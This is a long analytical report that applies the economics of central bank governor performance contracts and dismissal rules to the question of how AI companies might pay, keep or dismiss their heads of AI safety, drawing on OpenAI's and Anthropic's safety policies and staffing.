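# Performance contracts for central bank governors as a model for heads of AI safety

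## Background: what governors and heads of AI safety are hired to do

A performance contract is an agreement that makes an office-holder's pay, reappointment or removal depend on a stated measure of performance. Economists have studied such contracts closely for central bank governors, and in the 1990s they showed that a contract penalising inflation could give a governor the right incentives. New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 had already let the government remove the central bank's governor for missing an agreed inflation target. AI companies now employ people to judge and limit the dangers of the companies' own models. Could a company pay, keep or dismiss such a person according to how safe its AI turns out to be?

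Both posts involve what economists call a principal–agent relationship, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who has their own interests and information. A patient who hires a surgeon, for example, can see whether the operation worked but mostly cannot see how much care the surgeon took. The result doesn't reliably show this, because it also depends on luck. Paying for results gives the agent a reason to take care, but it also makes their pay depend on luck. The more luck affects the result, the less the pay reflects what the agent did.

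### Why governments hand over monetary policy

People usually delegate to save time or get expertise. A government that lets a central bank set interest rates also does so because it expects to face a temptation later and doubts that it will resist.

Suppose that every January a union and a group of employers fix wages for the year, based on what the money will buy. The government promises to hold inflation to 2 per cent. Both sides believe it and agree on a 3 per cent rise, which would leave workers about 1 per cent better off. In March the government cuts interest rates and lets prices rise by 5 per cent instead. Employers now sell at higher prices while paying the wages agreed in January, so they hire more people. Output grows and unemployment falls, perhaps just before an election, but the workers' wages buy about 2 per cent less than before.

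The union learns from its mistake. Next January it expects inflation of 5 per cent and asks for a 6 per cent raise, whatever the government promises, because it can work out what the government will want to do in March. If the government keeps inflation at 2 per cent, wages rise faster than prices and firms lay people off. If it lets inflation rise to 5 per cent, the country has no more jobs than if the union had expected 2 per cent and been right. Economists call the extra 3 percentage points the inflation bias. It can arise even when the January promise is sincere and nobody makes a mistake, because the best policy before the wage deal differs from the best policy after it.

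One solution is for the government to give up the decision. A governor who serves a fixed term and never stands for election has less to gain from a boom in March, but may still like low unemployment or want to be reappointed by a minister who does. The government therefore uses a contract to tie the governor's reward, or the job itself, to inflation, and leaves the governor to set the interest rate. Unions and employers can read the contract, and if they believe it, they settle for 3 per cent again. The government thus gains by limiting its own power, which is an odd feature of this kind of delegation and an important one for the comparison with AI.

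### What a head of AI safety decides

In this report, "head of AI safety" means the person an AI company makes responsible for judging and limiting the dangers of its models, whatever their job title. Several people in one company may share the job.

OpenAI has had a "head of preparedness", a post in its Safety Systems team, according to Business Today's *$5,55,000 plus equity* (2025). Quartz reported from the job listing that the holder would run the technical strategy behind the company's policy on severe risks and coordinate its capability tests, threat models and safeguards into an "operationally scalable safety pipeline".

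The policy is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company sets two capability thresholds for each area. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

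Before OpenAI decides whether to release a powerful model, staff test what it can do and write reports on the results and the planned safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reads both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The committee became an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

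The chief executive or designee also appoints the advisory group's members, for renewable one-year terms, and its chair, which OpenAI expects to rotate. The framework's appendix on decision-making mentions the leader of the safety organisation only as overseeing the policy with the group, and gives that person no separate vote or veto. Under the 2025 rules, then, OpenAI's head of safety gathers evidence and advises, whereas a central bank governor sets the interest rate. A contract that punished the head of safety for a bad release could therefore punish someone who had argued against that release.

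Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a different title. A version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that preceded the February 2026 rewrite committed the company to maintaining the position of Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who makes sure the company carries out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the role from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who stayed on as chief technology officer. Both men held it alongside a senior technical job. A bonus, or the loss of one of two titles, would probably matter little to a founder. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic selects part of its board, the board selects the chief executive, and the chief executive hires the staff.

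Looser forms of accountability are common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the research organisation METR, finds some commitment to internal or external oversight in all of them. But this category is broad enough to include stated intentions, such as having a board committee look at decisions, which are much weaker than a contract with a named person.

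### Who has held OpenAI's post, and on what terms

OpenAI set up its preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry, an MIT researcher, and later moved him to work on AI reasoning (Mint, *'Things to move fast'*). In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head at $555,000 a year plus equity (Fortune, 2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned applicants that "this will be a stressful job".

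Altman announced in February 2026 that he had chosen Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) described the advertised figure as the top of a range for base pay. Neither Tang nor Mint reported what pay Scandinaro accepted, how much equity he received, or whether any of his pay depended on performance.

The equity could easily be the larger part of the package. Stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. One person's package can differ greatly from the average, but if the head of preparedness received anything near it, most of the reward would have moved with the value of the company, which depends only partly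 on safety.

The arrangement soon changed. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who held the separate title of head of safety, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president (Stan 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of that month, and the company denied it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety". In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risk areas. Adnkronos reported that Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI systems (*OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*).

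Whichever account of the team is right, the man Altman hired in February to lead preparedness had different responsibilities by August. That is a practical problem for any contract modelled on a central bank governor's. Harm from a model may be discovered months or years after its release, so such a contract can work only if the same person was responsible for the same decisions throughout that period, or if there is at least a record of who was responsible for which.

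### The temptation on the company's side

An AI company can face a problem like the government's in March. It promises not to release or keep developing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The promise is easy to keep while no model is near the threshold, but keeping it requires a sacrifice once a model is ready and a competitor is about to launch.

Safety measures can add considerable expense and delay. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new monitoring of its most capable models would add roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It had also paused training for about two weeks. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises a later essay in which OpenAI said that a pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often made safety decisions without knowing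 whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. When the company concluded in August 2026 that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached that level, it paused work on Astra and announced that it was rewriting the framework, which it said no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, and METR found provisions for updating in all twelve policies it compared. A sceptic will still see a rule being changed just as it begins to apply. Outsiders would find it hard to tell an honest revision from a convenient one, at least until the new text is in use.

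The framework also has an escape clause for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. New Zealand's inflation agreements likewise listed permitted reasons for missing the target, but OpenAI both writes its own exceptions and decides when they apply.

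A deeper difference is who gets hurt when a promise is broken. A government that breaks its inflation promise faces higher wage claims, which is why it wants to be bound by it. Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who never dealt with the company. The company gains from a credible promise only to the extent that customers, staff, investors or regulators reward it, or competitors show restraint in response. It may therefore rationally prefer a head of safety with a modest contract and modest powers. In that case the public, which does not do the hiring, has the strongest interest in a strict contract.

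### Pay, tenure and removal

Whoever writes the contract can influence the appointee through pay, tenure and removal. Pay includes salary, bonus and equity, any of which can rise or fall with the chosen performance measure. Tenure is the length of the appointment and the conditions for renewing it. Removal is the power to end the appointment early, and its effect depends heavily on who holds that power and on what grounds they may use it.

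A long, secure term protects an official who gives unwelcome advice, but it also protects a negligent one. Short renewable terms keep officials attentive, but mainly to whoever decides on renewal. Appointments to OpenAI's advisory group are of this kind, lasting one year, and the appendix that creates them lists no grounds for removal. New Zealand's 1989 Act listed the grounds on which the government could remove the governor, including misconduct and inadequate performance on the agreed target. The government could not remove the governor merely because a minister disliked an interest rate decision.

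| | Central bank governor | Head of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who delegates | The government, through a law or a written agreement | The company, usually through its chief executive |
| Temptation to correct | Raising inflation for a short boom once wages are fixed | Releasing or training a model without adequate safeguards once delay becomes costly |
| Measure | Change in a consumer price index | No agreed one; candidates include incidents, test results and compliance with required steps |
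| How often the principal observes it | Monthly or quarterly | Test results with each major model; severe accidents rarely, if ever |
| Agent's control over it | Strong but delayed: the governor sets the interest rate, while oil prices, taxes and other shocks also move inflation | Partial: the head of safety tests and advises, and at OpenAI the chief executive decides |
| Who judges | Ministers, the bank's board and the public | The chief executive, with review by the board |

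The comparison is an analogy, so each row needs its own justification. Some of the gaps could be closed. For instance, a board could appoint the head of safety itself and give that person a veto over releases, which would bring the job closer to a governor's. The performance measure is harder to fix. A statistics office outside the central bank normally compiles the price index, so a governor cannot improve the figure by changing how it is collected. The head of preparedness in OpenAI's listing, however, would coordinate the tests that show how dangerous a model is. If the company tied that person's bonus to the results, they would have a reason to choose easier tests.

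## Theory: pay that falls as inflation rises

Two equations can describe the January wage deal and what follows it, and an economist can use them to calculate how large a governor's penalty should be. In *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, Carl Walsh (1995) treated the government as the principal and the governor as the agent. He found that a reward tied to inflation alone could remove the inflation bias while leaving the governor free to cushion the economy against shocks. Earlier proposals had generally lowered inflation but worsened the response to shocks.

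### The inflation bias in two equations

Let x be the output gap, the percentage by which a country's production exceeds or falls short of its normal level. Let π be inflation, counted from the rate that is best for the country. If the best rate is 2 per cent, π = 3 means that prices are rising by 5 per cent a year. The first equation describes what moves output:

x = a(π − πᵉ) + e

Here πᵉ is the inflation that unions and employers expected when they fixed wages, and a is the extra output that each point of surprise inflation brings. The last term, e, is a shock that nobody foresaw in January, such as a drought or a jump in the price of imported oil. The second equation adds up the harm to society:

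L = ½[λ(x − k)² + π²]

The loss L grows with the square of each miss, so one large miss does more harm than several small ones that add up to the same size. The weight λ measures how much output matters relative to inflation. The government would like output to be k per cent above its normal level, perhaps because it thinks taxes keep employment too low. If k were zero, the government would not be tempted to use inflation to raise output.

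The shock arrives after wages are fixed, and the governor sees it before choosing inflation. (A real governor sets an interest rate and waits.)

Suppose that a = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 4, and that there is no shock. If everyone expects π = 0 and the governor delivers it, output is normal and the loss is 4. The governor can cut the loss to about 2.7 by unexpectedly raising inflation to 1.33, which lifts output by the same amount. But unions can work this out too, so they will expect π = 2, the only expected rate that the governor has no reason to depart from. Output is then normal, inflation is 2 points too high, and the loss is 6. Holding inflation at zero when wages already allow for 2 would be worse still, with output 2 per cent below normal and a loss of 9.

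The general formula comes from asking when the governor stops. A little more inflation raises output, which reduces the loss at a rate of aλ(k − x) per point, but it also adds to the loss at a rate of π. The governor stops where the two are equal:

π = aλ(k − x)

Surprises and shocks average out to zero, so the output gap does too, and average inflation is aλk. This is the inflation bias, which with these numbers is 1 × 0.5 × 4 = 2. Economists call this outcome "discretion" because the governor decides freely after wages are fixed.

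Solving the equations with the shock included gives

π = aλk − [aλ/(1 + a²λ)]e  and  x = e/(1 + a²λ)

The second term in the formula for inflation is useful because it softens the fall in output after a bad shock. When e is negative, the governor lets inflation rise, with these numbers by a third of a point for each point of shock. A drought with e = −3 therefore brings inflation of 2 + 1 = 3 per cent, and output falls by 2 per cent instead of 3.

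### A charge for each point of inflation

A government could forbid any inflation above the best rate. This would remove the bias, but the governor could no longer cushion the drought, and output would fall by the full 3 per cent.

Walsh's contract instead charges the governor an amount t for every point of inflation, so the governor minimises L + tπ. The extra charge changes the stopping point to π = aλ(k − x) − t. If the government sets t = aλk, the k drops out and leaves

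π = −aλx

This is the policy the government would have chosen in January if it could have bound itself. Average inflation is zero, and the governor still lets inflation rise when output falls. In the example, the charge is 2 per point of inflation.

| Arrangement | Inflation after a shock of −3 | Output gap after a shock of −3 | Loss after a shock of −3 | Loss after a shock of +3 | Average loss |
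|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 3 | −2 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Strict zero inflation | 0 | −3 | 12.25 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Linear inflation contract | 1 | −2 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The losses exclude the governor's penalty, which is a transfer from one person to the Treasury. In the good year the strict rule does best, since output comes close to the 4 per cent that the government wanted and inflation stays at zero. But the government has to choose an arrangement before it knows what kind of year it will be, and if both shocks are equally likely, the contract has the lowest average loss. The strict rule does worse as the shocks get larger, and if their standard deviation exceeds about 4.9 per cent, the country would do better to let the governor inflate at will than to forbid inflation.

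### Why the penalty is a straight line

Without a contract the governor chooses π = aλ(k − x), while the ideal policy is π = −aλx. The difference is aλk every year, with or without a drought, so a constant charge per point of inflation removes it exactly. To write the contract, the government needs to know a, λ and k, but not the shock x. Walsh found that the contract works even if the governor has private information about the economy.

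A penalty that grew steeper with inflation would somewhat distort the governor's response to shocks. Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint a "conservative" central banker, someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. Suppose the governor puts twice society's weight on π². The bias falls from 2 to 1, but after the drought the governor lets inflation rise by only 0.6 of a point instead of 1. Inflation is then 1.6, the output gap is −2.4 and society's loss is 11.52, which is lower than under discretion but higher than the contract's 9.5.

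When pay falls in a straight line as inflation rises, the governor can lose pay for doing what the country needs. In the drought year, that means letting inflation rise to 1, which reduces the governor's pay by 2 units. In the good year, inflation is −1 and pay rises by 2 units. These changes cancel out over time, but a deduction in any one year is no evidence that the governor did badly.

Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini published a generalisation of Walsh's work in 1993, before his article appeared in its final form. Muscatelli (1998), in *Inflation Contracts and Inflation Targets Under Uncertainty*, credits both papers with extending the theory to cases in which the bank controls inflation imperfectly or cannot foresee every shock. The best policy is still attainable in these cases, but it may require a state-contingent contract, whose terms change with the condition of the economy.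 Muscatelli adds that such contracts may be difficult to design, and that a fixed contract can still be worth having if it prevents more harm than its errors cause.

One reason for changing the terms is that unemployment tends to persist. Many people remain out of work after a recession, which makes the temptation to inflate stronger than usual. A constant charge is therefore too small in bad times and too large in good ones. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found that when unemployment persists, a contract with a constant charge removes the average inflation bias but leaves the part that varies with economic conditions.

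### What has to be true

The government must be able to tell from the inflation figures whether the governor kept to the contract, but a decision takes one and a half to two years to affect inflation, according to Svensson's *Inflation Forecast Targeting* (1996). Other shocks arrive in the meantime, and a governor who misses the target can blame them, sometimes correctly. Svensson's solution was to judge the bank by its own forecast. If the forecast for two years ahead equals the target, the governor has done everything possible, and any later miss comes from events that nobody could have offset in time. The government can then evaluate the governor much sooner, but it has to rely on a forecast that the bank itself produces.

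The public must also believe that the government will collect the penalty. Bennett McCallum objected that the contract merely moves the temptation from the governor to the government, which would have its own reasons not to enforce it. Walsh showed that threatening to dismiss any governor who lets inflation rise above a critical value can have the same effect as the contract.

Some economists doubt that governors fall into the trap. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, asked why a central banker who understands the model would choose the bad outcome over the good one. In a model that lasts a single year, the banker does so because wages are already fixed and restraint brings no later benefit. Real governors serve for several years and can build a reputation for keeping inflation low. The more they care about that reputation, the less a contract can add.

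### A governor who shares society's preferences

A contract based on inflation alone gives the best policy only if the central bank weighs unemployment against inflation as society does. Walsh stated this condition in another article of the same year, *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995). It is the most important condition, but it is easy to overlook because the governor in the example minimises the same L as everybody else. The penalty makes a small correction to a governor who already cares about both unemployment and inflation.

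The same contract introduces an error if the governor cares only about inflation and the pay. Without the contract, this governor would have no temptation to inflate and would keep π at zero. But the charge of 2 per point also pays 2 for every point below zero, so the governor keeps inflation at −2 whether or not there is a drought. The loss is 14.25 in the drought year and averages 8.25 over the good and bad years. Both figures are worse than under discretion with no contract.

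Walsh showed that letting the central bank choose its own measure of success does not solve the problem. Rogoff had argued that society gains by appointing a governor who is more averse to inflation than society is. By the same reasoning, that governor would gain by handing policy to someone even more averse. A governor free to choose the measure therefore ends up with one that ignores unemployment entirely, however much the public cares about unemployment. Walsh concluded that the bank should not set its short-run targets alone, and that the government should have to publicly announce any changes it makes to them.

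### A governor who cares about the money

The penalty also has to matter to the governor. Walsh's model assumes that the governor values one unit of reward as much as one unit of national welfare. Muscatelli remarks that economists in this field assume such a common unit, although finding one is hard in practice. If the governor cares only a tenth as much about a unit of pay, the charge has to be 20 per point instead of 2. Walsh acknowledged that the contract might need to be high-powered, with pay changing a great deal with inflation, and that governments might find this difficult to implement.

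*Central Banker Contracts, Incomplete Information, and Monetary Policy Surprises* (Chortareas and Miller, 2002) considers what happens when the government does not know how much the governor cares about pay. It compares a "selfish" governor, who responds to the contract, with a "benevolent" one, who cares only about social welfare. The benevolent governor shares the government's wish for higher output, accepts a contract written for a selfish person, and lets the public expect zero inflation. They then raise inflation to 1.33, the same level as without a contract, because they care about output and not about the fine. They also have an incentive to appear selfish when the government is choosing a governor.

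The country gains from the deception in that first year, as the loss falls from 4 to about 2.7, but the gain disappears once unions suspect what kind of governor they have. Chortareas and Miller proposed a scheme lasting several periods, combined with an inflation target or a conservative appointee, that would lead a benevolent governor either to keep the contract or to turn down the job. They concluded that contracts need broader constitutional arrangements when the government cannot see the governor's motives.

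Pay may not be the only way to change the governor's incentives. In *Central Banking as a Political Principal-Agent Problem*, Fratianni, von Hagen and Waller traced the incentive problem to close relations between central bankers and the politicians in office, especially around elections. They found that either personal independence from the government or performance-related pay could produce the best response to shocks. If they are right, a secure term of office might sometimes replace the pay penalty.

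### A low target in place of a fine

The economist Christopher Waller thought performance contracts could become the foundation for central bank design in the twenty-first century, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Want Central Bankers to "Do the Right Thing"?* (1995). But he conceded that they might be politically infeasible. New Zealand, the country closest to the idea, had already decided against linking its governor's pay to inflation.

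Svensson offered governments a way to get the same result without fines. The government gives the bank an inflation target below the rate it really wants, lower by exactly the amount of the bias. In the example it wants π = 0 and sets a target of −2. If the best rate is 2 per cent, the bank must aim for price rises of zero. The governor now minimises ½[λ(x − k)² + (π + 2)²]. Multiplying out the last term shows why this works:

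½(π + 2)² = ½π² + 2π + 2

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss from inflation, and the second is Walsh's fine of 2 per point of inflation. The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect the governor's decisions. A governor who dislikes missing the target therefore behaves like one who pays the fine, and inflation, π, averages zero.

Svensson thought that targets looked much easier to introduce than linear contracts, and politically he was surely right, because no minister has to defend a bonus. But a bank that works this way deliberately misses its target, by an average of 2 points in the example, and he accepted that the public might not fully believe such a target. The scheme also requires the governor to be committed to the official target, and a government that could rely on that commitment would already have solved much of its problem.

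With persistent unemployment, Svensson's best scheme combined a conservative governor with a target that changed with economic conditions. A published comment, also titled *Optimal Inflation Targets, "Conservative" Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, objected that a movable target might lose credibility and showed that fixed terms could produce the same policy. When a target rises during a recession, people have reason to wonder whether it was raised because of the economy or because of the next election.

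### When nobody knows what the governor wants

A government learns a candidate's true preferences only after the appointment, if at all. *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences* (Beetsma and Jensen, 1998) found that under this uncertainty, the best linear contract does strictly better than the best inflation target.

In the example, suppose that the new governor gives inflation only half the weight that everyone assumed, that no shock arrives, and that the public expects π = 0. Under the target of −2, inflation rises to 1, because the penalty for missing the target depends on how much the governor cares about inflation, and so is also only half as strong as planned. Under the contract, inflation stays at zero, because the fine is 2 per point whatever the governor thinks about inflation, and it still cancels the temptation to raise output.

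Schaling, Hoeberichts and Eijffinger (1998), in *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, also found that the contract works better than the target, but they disagreed with Beetsma and Jensen about how to set each one. In their model, a lenient governor raises inflation by more than an equally strict one lowers it. In one example, inflation would be 0.50 per cent if the governor had the expected preferences. A shift towards leniency raises it to 0.67 per cent, while an equal shift towards strictness lowers it only to 0.40 per cent. Uncertainty alone therefore raises expected inflation, so the government has to set a lower target, but the best fine per point stays the same.

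Beetsma and Jensen reached the opposite conclusion, that the fine should depend on the degree of uncertainty and the target should not. The results differ because they assumed that any extra weight on inflation comes with an equal reduction in the weight on output, which prevents uncertainty from affecting expected inflation. Muscatelli made the same assumption and got the same result. He saw it as a practical argument for targets, since the government can set one without knowing how widely the candidates' views differ. A minister has no obvious way to discover which assumption is true, so I would trust the ranking, which is the same in all three papers, more than any formula for the size of the fine.

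Muscatelli also found that a government can do better by setting policy itself than by delegating. If candidates' preferences vary enough, the erratic policy of a governor chosen at random may do more harm than the inflation bias. He suggested that this might explain why countries with broad agreement on the costs of inflation are keener on independent central banks. Beetsma and Jensen also warned that the extra variability could outweigh the benefits of delegation. Appointing someone somewhat more averse to inflation than the average citizen reduces the risk, as does giving the decision to a committee.

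### Who pays for the contract, and who can refuse it

In Walsh's model, the government does not care how much it pays the governor. Chortareas and Miller (2000), in *Monetary Policy Delegation, Contract Costs, and Contract Targets*, thought this unrealistic, because the governor's pay comes out of taxes and voters may resent a large bonus. They found that a government that cares about the cost sets the fine for inflation too low and leaves part of the inflation bias in place, though never more than half.

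A government that wants to save money would set a smaller fine because it collects more when some inflation remains. In the example, a fine of t per point leaves average inflation of 2 − t, so the government collects t(2 − t) a year on average. At Walsh's fine of 2, average inflation and revenue are both zero. Revenue is highest at a fine of 1, which leaves average inflation of 1. A government that cared only about its budget would choose 1 and accept half the inflation bias. One that valued a unit of money as much as a unit of welfare would choose 1.33 and accept a third of the bias. Francisco Candel-Sánchez and Juan Cristóbal Campoy-Miñarro also arrived at 1.33 in 2004 and questioned whether Walsh's contract was optimal.

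Chortareas and Miller later changed their minds in *The Walsh Contracts for Central Bankers Are Optimal After All!* (2006). They pointed out that the earlier calculations, including their own, had ignored the governor's freedom to refuse the job. A candidate who expects to pay fines asks for a higher fixed salary to cover them. The government then pays back in salary what it collects in fines, so it gains nothing by tolerating inflation, and the best fine is 2 again. Chortareas and Miller added that if the government could impose any terms it liked, it could cut the fixed salary without limit.

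This reply is convincing for a candidate who is close to refusing, but weaker for one who wants the post for its prestige or the jobs that may follow. Someone who takes a job for the prestige can still dislike losing money, although Chortareas and Miller argued that such a person would have no reason to respond to the contract. There may also be a limit, such as a minimum set by civil service rules, that stops the salary from falling far enough to offset the value of the prestige. The governor would then accept slightly worse terms without leaving, and the government could again profit from a low fine.

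Chortareas and Miller's first paper also proposed a fine on output above its normal level instead of on inflation. They called excess inflation the symptom and the wish for extra output the disease. Output averages its normal level whatever the fine, so the government can't gain revenue by setting the fine wrongly. The contract therefore removes the whole bias, however much the government cares about its cost. This fine would be harder to apply in practice, because a statistics office can publish a price index but economists can only estimate the normal level of output.

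### What a safety post would need

For this result to apply to an AI company, the head of AI safety would need a decision to make and a measure of danger that responded to that decision soon enough to affect their pay. The contract's writer would have to know the size of the temptation, the equivalent of k, although the gain from an early release can change whenever a competitor launches a model. The head of safety would also have to weigh a model's benefits against its risks roughly as the public does. Someone who cared only about safety, and also lost pay for each unit of risk, might block useful models that were safe enough, like the governor who holds inflation at −2. Someone who shared the company's eagerness to release and thought little about pay would ignore the penalty, as the benevolent governor does, and the penalty would look small anyway beside equity that gained value with each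 successful launch. If the board could not judge a candidate's motives, a fixed deduction would probably be more reliable than a stated goal that the candidate was trusted to take seriously. The candidate would also have to be free to refuse the job, so the company would pay a higher salary to cover the deductions the candidate expected. The company would then have to take the money back after a release that it had profited from.

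## Theory: dismissal for missed targets, and who enforces it

A government that cannot fine its central bank governor can still dismiss them. If the governor values the office, the threat of dismissal can discourage inflation as a fine would. But the government has to set an inflation limit that lets a governor who acts correctly keep the job, and it has to be willing to fire one who doesn't.

### How much the job has to be worth

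In the example economy without a shock, a governor whom unions trust to deliver zero inflation can reduce the loss by 1.33 by letting inflation rise to 1.33. Suppose the government has announced that it will dismiss any governor who lets inflation rise above zero. The governor now compares a gain of 1.33 with the value of the job, V, in the same units, and stays at zero if the job is worth more. In general, the threat works if

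V > (aλk)² / [2(1 + a²λ)]

The government needs to know only that V is large enough. Under Walsh's linear contract, it has to know how much the governor cares about each unit of pay, because a charge that is too high or too low distorts policy.

A dismissal rule can also be one-sided. Under such a rule, a governor who cared only about inflation and pay would stop at zero inflation instead of −2, because going lower would earn no reward. Arayssi (2015), in *Transparent rules for deposing central bankers*, favoured one-sided rules because they discourage inflation while keeping the chance of dismissal low when supply shocks occur.

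### A governor dismissed because of a drought

Now suppose that a drought reduces output by 3 per cent and the limit is still zero. The best inflation rate is then 1 per cent, but a governor who allows it is dismissed. A governor who wants to keep the job therefore holds inflation at zero, and the country's loss is 12.25 instead of 9.5.

The drought raises the gain from breaking the limit to 4.08. A governor who values the job at only 3 would accept dismissal, and would then have no reason to hold inflation at 1, so it would rise to 2.33. A fine for each point of inflation would still restrain this governor, but the threat of dismissal has no further effect once dismissal is certain.

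The solution is to move the limit with the shock:

| Shock to output | Best inflation, used as the moving limit | Output gap at that inflation | Job value needed with a fixed limit of zero | Job value needed with the moving limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | −2 | 4.08 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| +3 | −1 | 2 | 0.08 | 1.33 |

With the moving limit, the temptation is the same in every year, so a job worth slightly more than 1.33 is always enough.

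Errors in the price index create a similar problem. Suppose the governor delivers inflation of 1 in the drought, but the statistics office overstates rents and reports 1.4. The limit should then be 1.4 too. If nobody discovers the error until later, the government can only allow a margin above the limit, and a governor who trusts the index can use that margin to inflate. Without a margin, a cautious governor will aim below the limit and make the recession worse.

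### New Zealand's Act as a dismissal rule

In *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?*, Walsh (1995) found that under the best dismissal rule, the government removes the governor whenever inflation exceeds a critical level that depends on supply shocks and on measurement error in the price index. He argued that New Zealand's Act had essentially this structure.

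The policy targets agreements between the finance minister and the governor were public documents that set a range of 0 to 2 per cent for consumer price inflation. They also listed the events that would justify a miss, such as a change in the prices of imports and exports, a change in sales taxes, or an animal disease that killed much of the country's livestock. Walsh pointed out that these were all supply shocks. The list did not include a surge in spending, which the governor could offset with higher interest rates. The Act also made the governor alone responsible for monetary policy, which made a dismissal rule much easier to apply than it would be in the United States, where a committee decides.

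Walsh found that letting the minister and the governor agree on a new target at any time gives the government a reason to set the limit too high from the start. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the limit is m and unions have fixed wages expecting inflation of m. The government can then gain (2 − m)²/3 by raising the limit and letting the governor inflate. The gain is 1.33 if the limit is zero, 0.33 if it is 1, and nothing if it is 2.

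Suppose also that the government loses 0.33 from the embarrassment of announcing a new limit. Unions will not believe a limit of zero, because the government would gain 1.33 by abandoning it and lose only 0.33. They will believe a limit of 1. The government therefore does best to set the limit at 1 openly and accept half of the inflation bias. In Walsh's own model, the bias likewise shrinks but does not disappear.

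### When the threat of firing is believable

As Walsh noted, a government with other candidates available loses little by firing a governor who has just produced a boom, since the replacement can do the same job. Before wages are fixed, the government wants the public to expect low inflation, so it benefits from being one that fires governors who inflate, even if it privately welcomes the boom that follows.

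In *When should central bankers be fired?*, Walsh (2002) examined whether a government would keep such a promise year after year. He used a trigger strategy, in which people trust the government until it breaks its word. In the example, a government that lets its governor inflate and keep the job gains 1.33 this year. From the following January, unions expect inflation of 2, which raises the annual loss from 4 to 6. If the government gives each year δ times the weight of the year before, the added future loss is 2δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds the gain of 1.33 if δ is above 0.4. If unions forgive the government after one bad year, δ has to be above 0.67.

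Most governments that expect to stay in power would probably pass either test, and Walsh also found the promise credible for reasonable parameter values in his model. A government that expects to lose an upcoming election might fail, because its successor will face most of the consequences.

His 2002 rule could also avoid arguments about which shocks count. It resembles a modified rule for nominal income, the money value of everything a country produces, which rises with both prices and output. In each row of the table above, inflation plus half the output gap equals zero. The government could therefore dismiss the governor whenever this sum is positive, without identifying the drought. A governor who raises inflation to 1 in a normal year also raises output by 1, so the sum is 1.5 and the governor is dismissed. But somebody has to estimate the output gap, and a governor facing dismissal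 would dispute the estimate.

Public trust can also enforce an inflation target when no one has the power to dismiss the governor. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, modelled a central bank under political pressure that varies over time and that outsiders cannot observe. The best rule that could survive without an outside enforcer was a cap on inflation. People continue to expect low inflation as long as the bank respects the cap. If it breaks the cap, they expect high inflation for a while, and the bank regains their trust only after a period of inflation high enough to punish the breach.

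Only the bank can see the pressure, so it cannot excuse itself by claiming that the pressure was exceptional. Halac and Yared found that when extreme pressure is rare enough, the best rule can be a tight cap that the bank occasionally breaks. A broken cap therefore does not prove that the government chose the wrong rule.

### Terms of office

A governor loses less from dismissal when less of the term is left. Suppose each year in office is worth 0.5, the governor serves a single five-year term, and the government fires them at the end of the year in which they break the limit. A governor who breaks it in the first year loses four years in office, worth 2. In the second year the loss is 1.5, which is still more than the temptation of 1.33. From the third year on it is 1 or less, so the threat of dismissal no longer deters them.

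A renewable term restores the threat. If renewal is certain for a governor who respects the limit, one who breaks it in the final year loses a new term, worth 2.5. If the chance of renewal is only 50%, the expected loss is 1.25, slightly too little to deter a breach. Renewal must also depend on inflation, because a minister who prefers governors who produce a boom before elections gives the governor a reason to inflate.

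Walsh made both points about Europe in 1995. The planned European Central Bank would give members of its governing board eight-year terms that could not be renewed, and he thought this removed one way of holding them to account. The governor of the Banque de France could serve a second six-year term, but reappointment did not depend on any measure that the public could check, so Walsh expected it to be a means of political influence more than of accountability.

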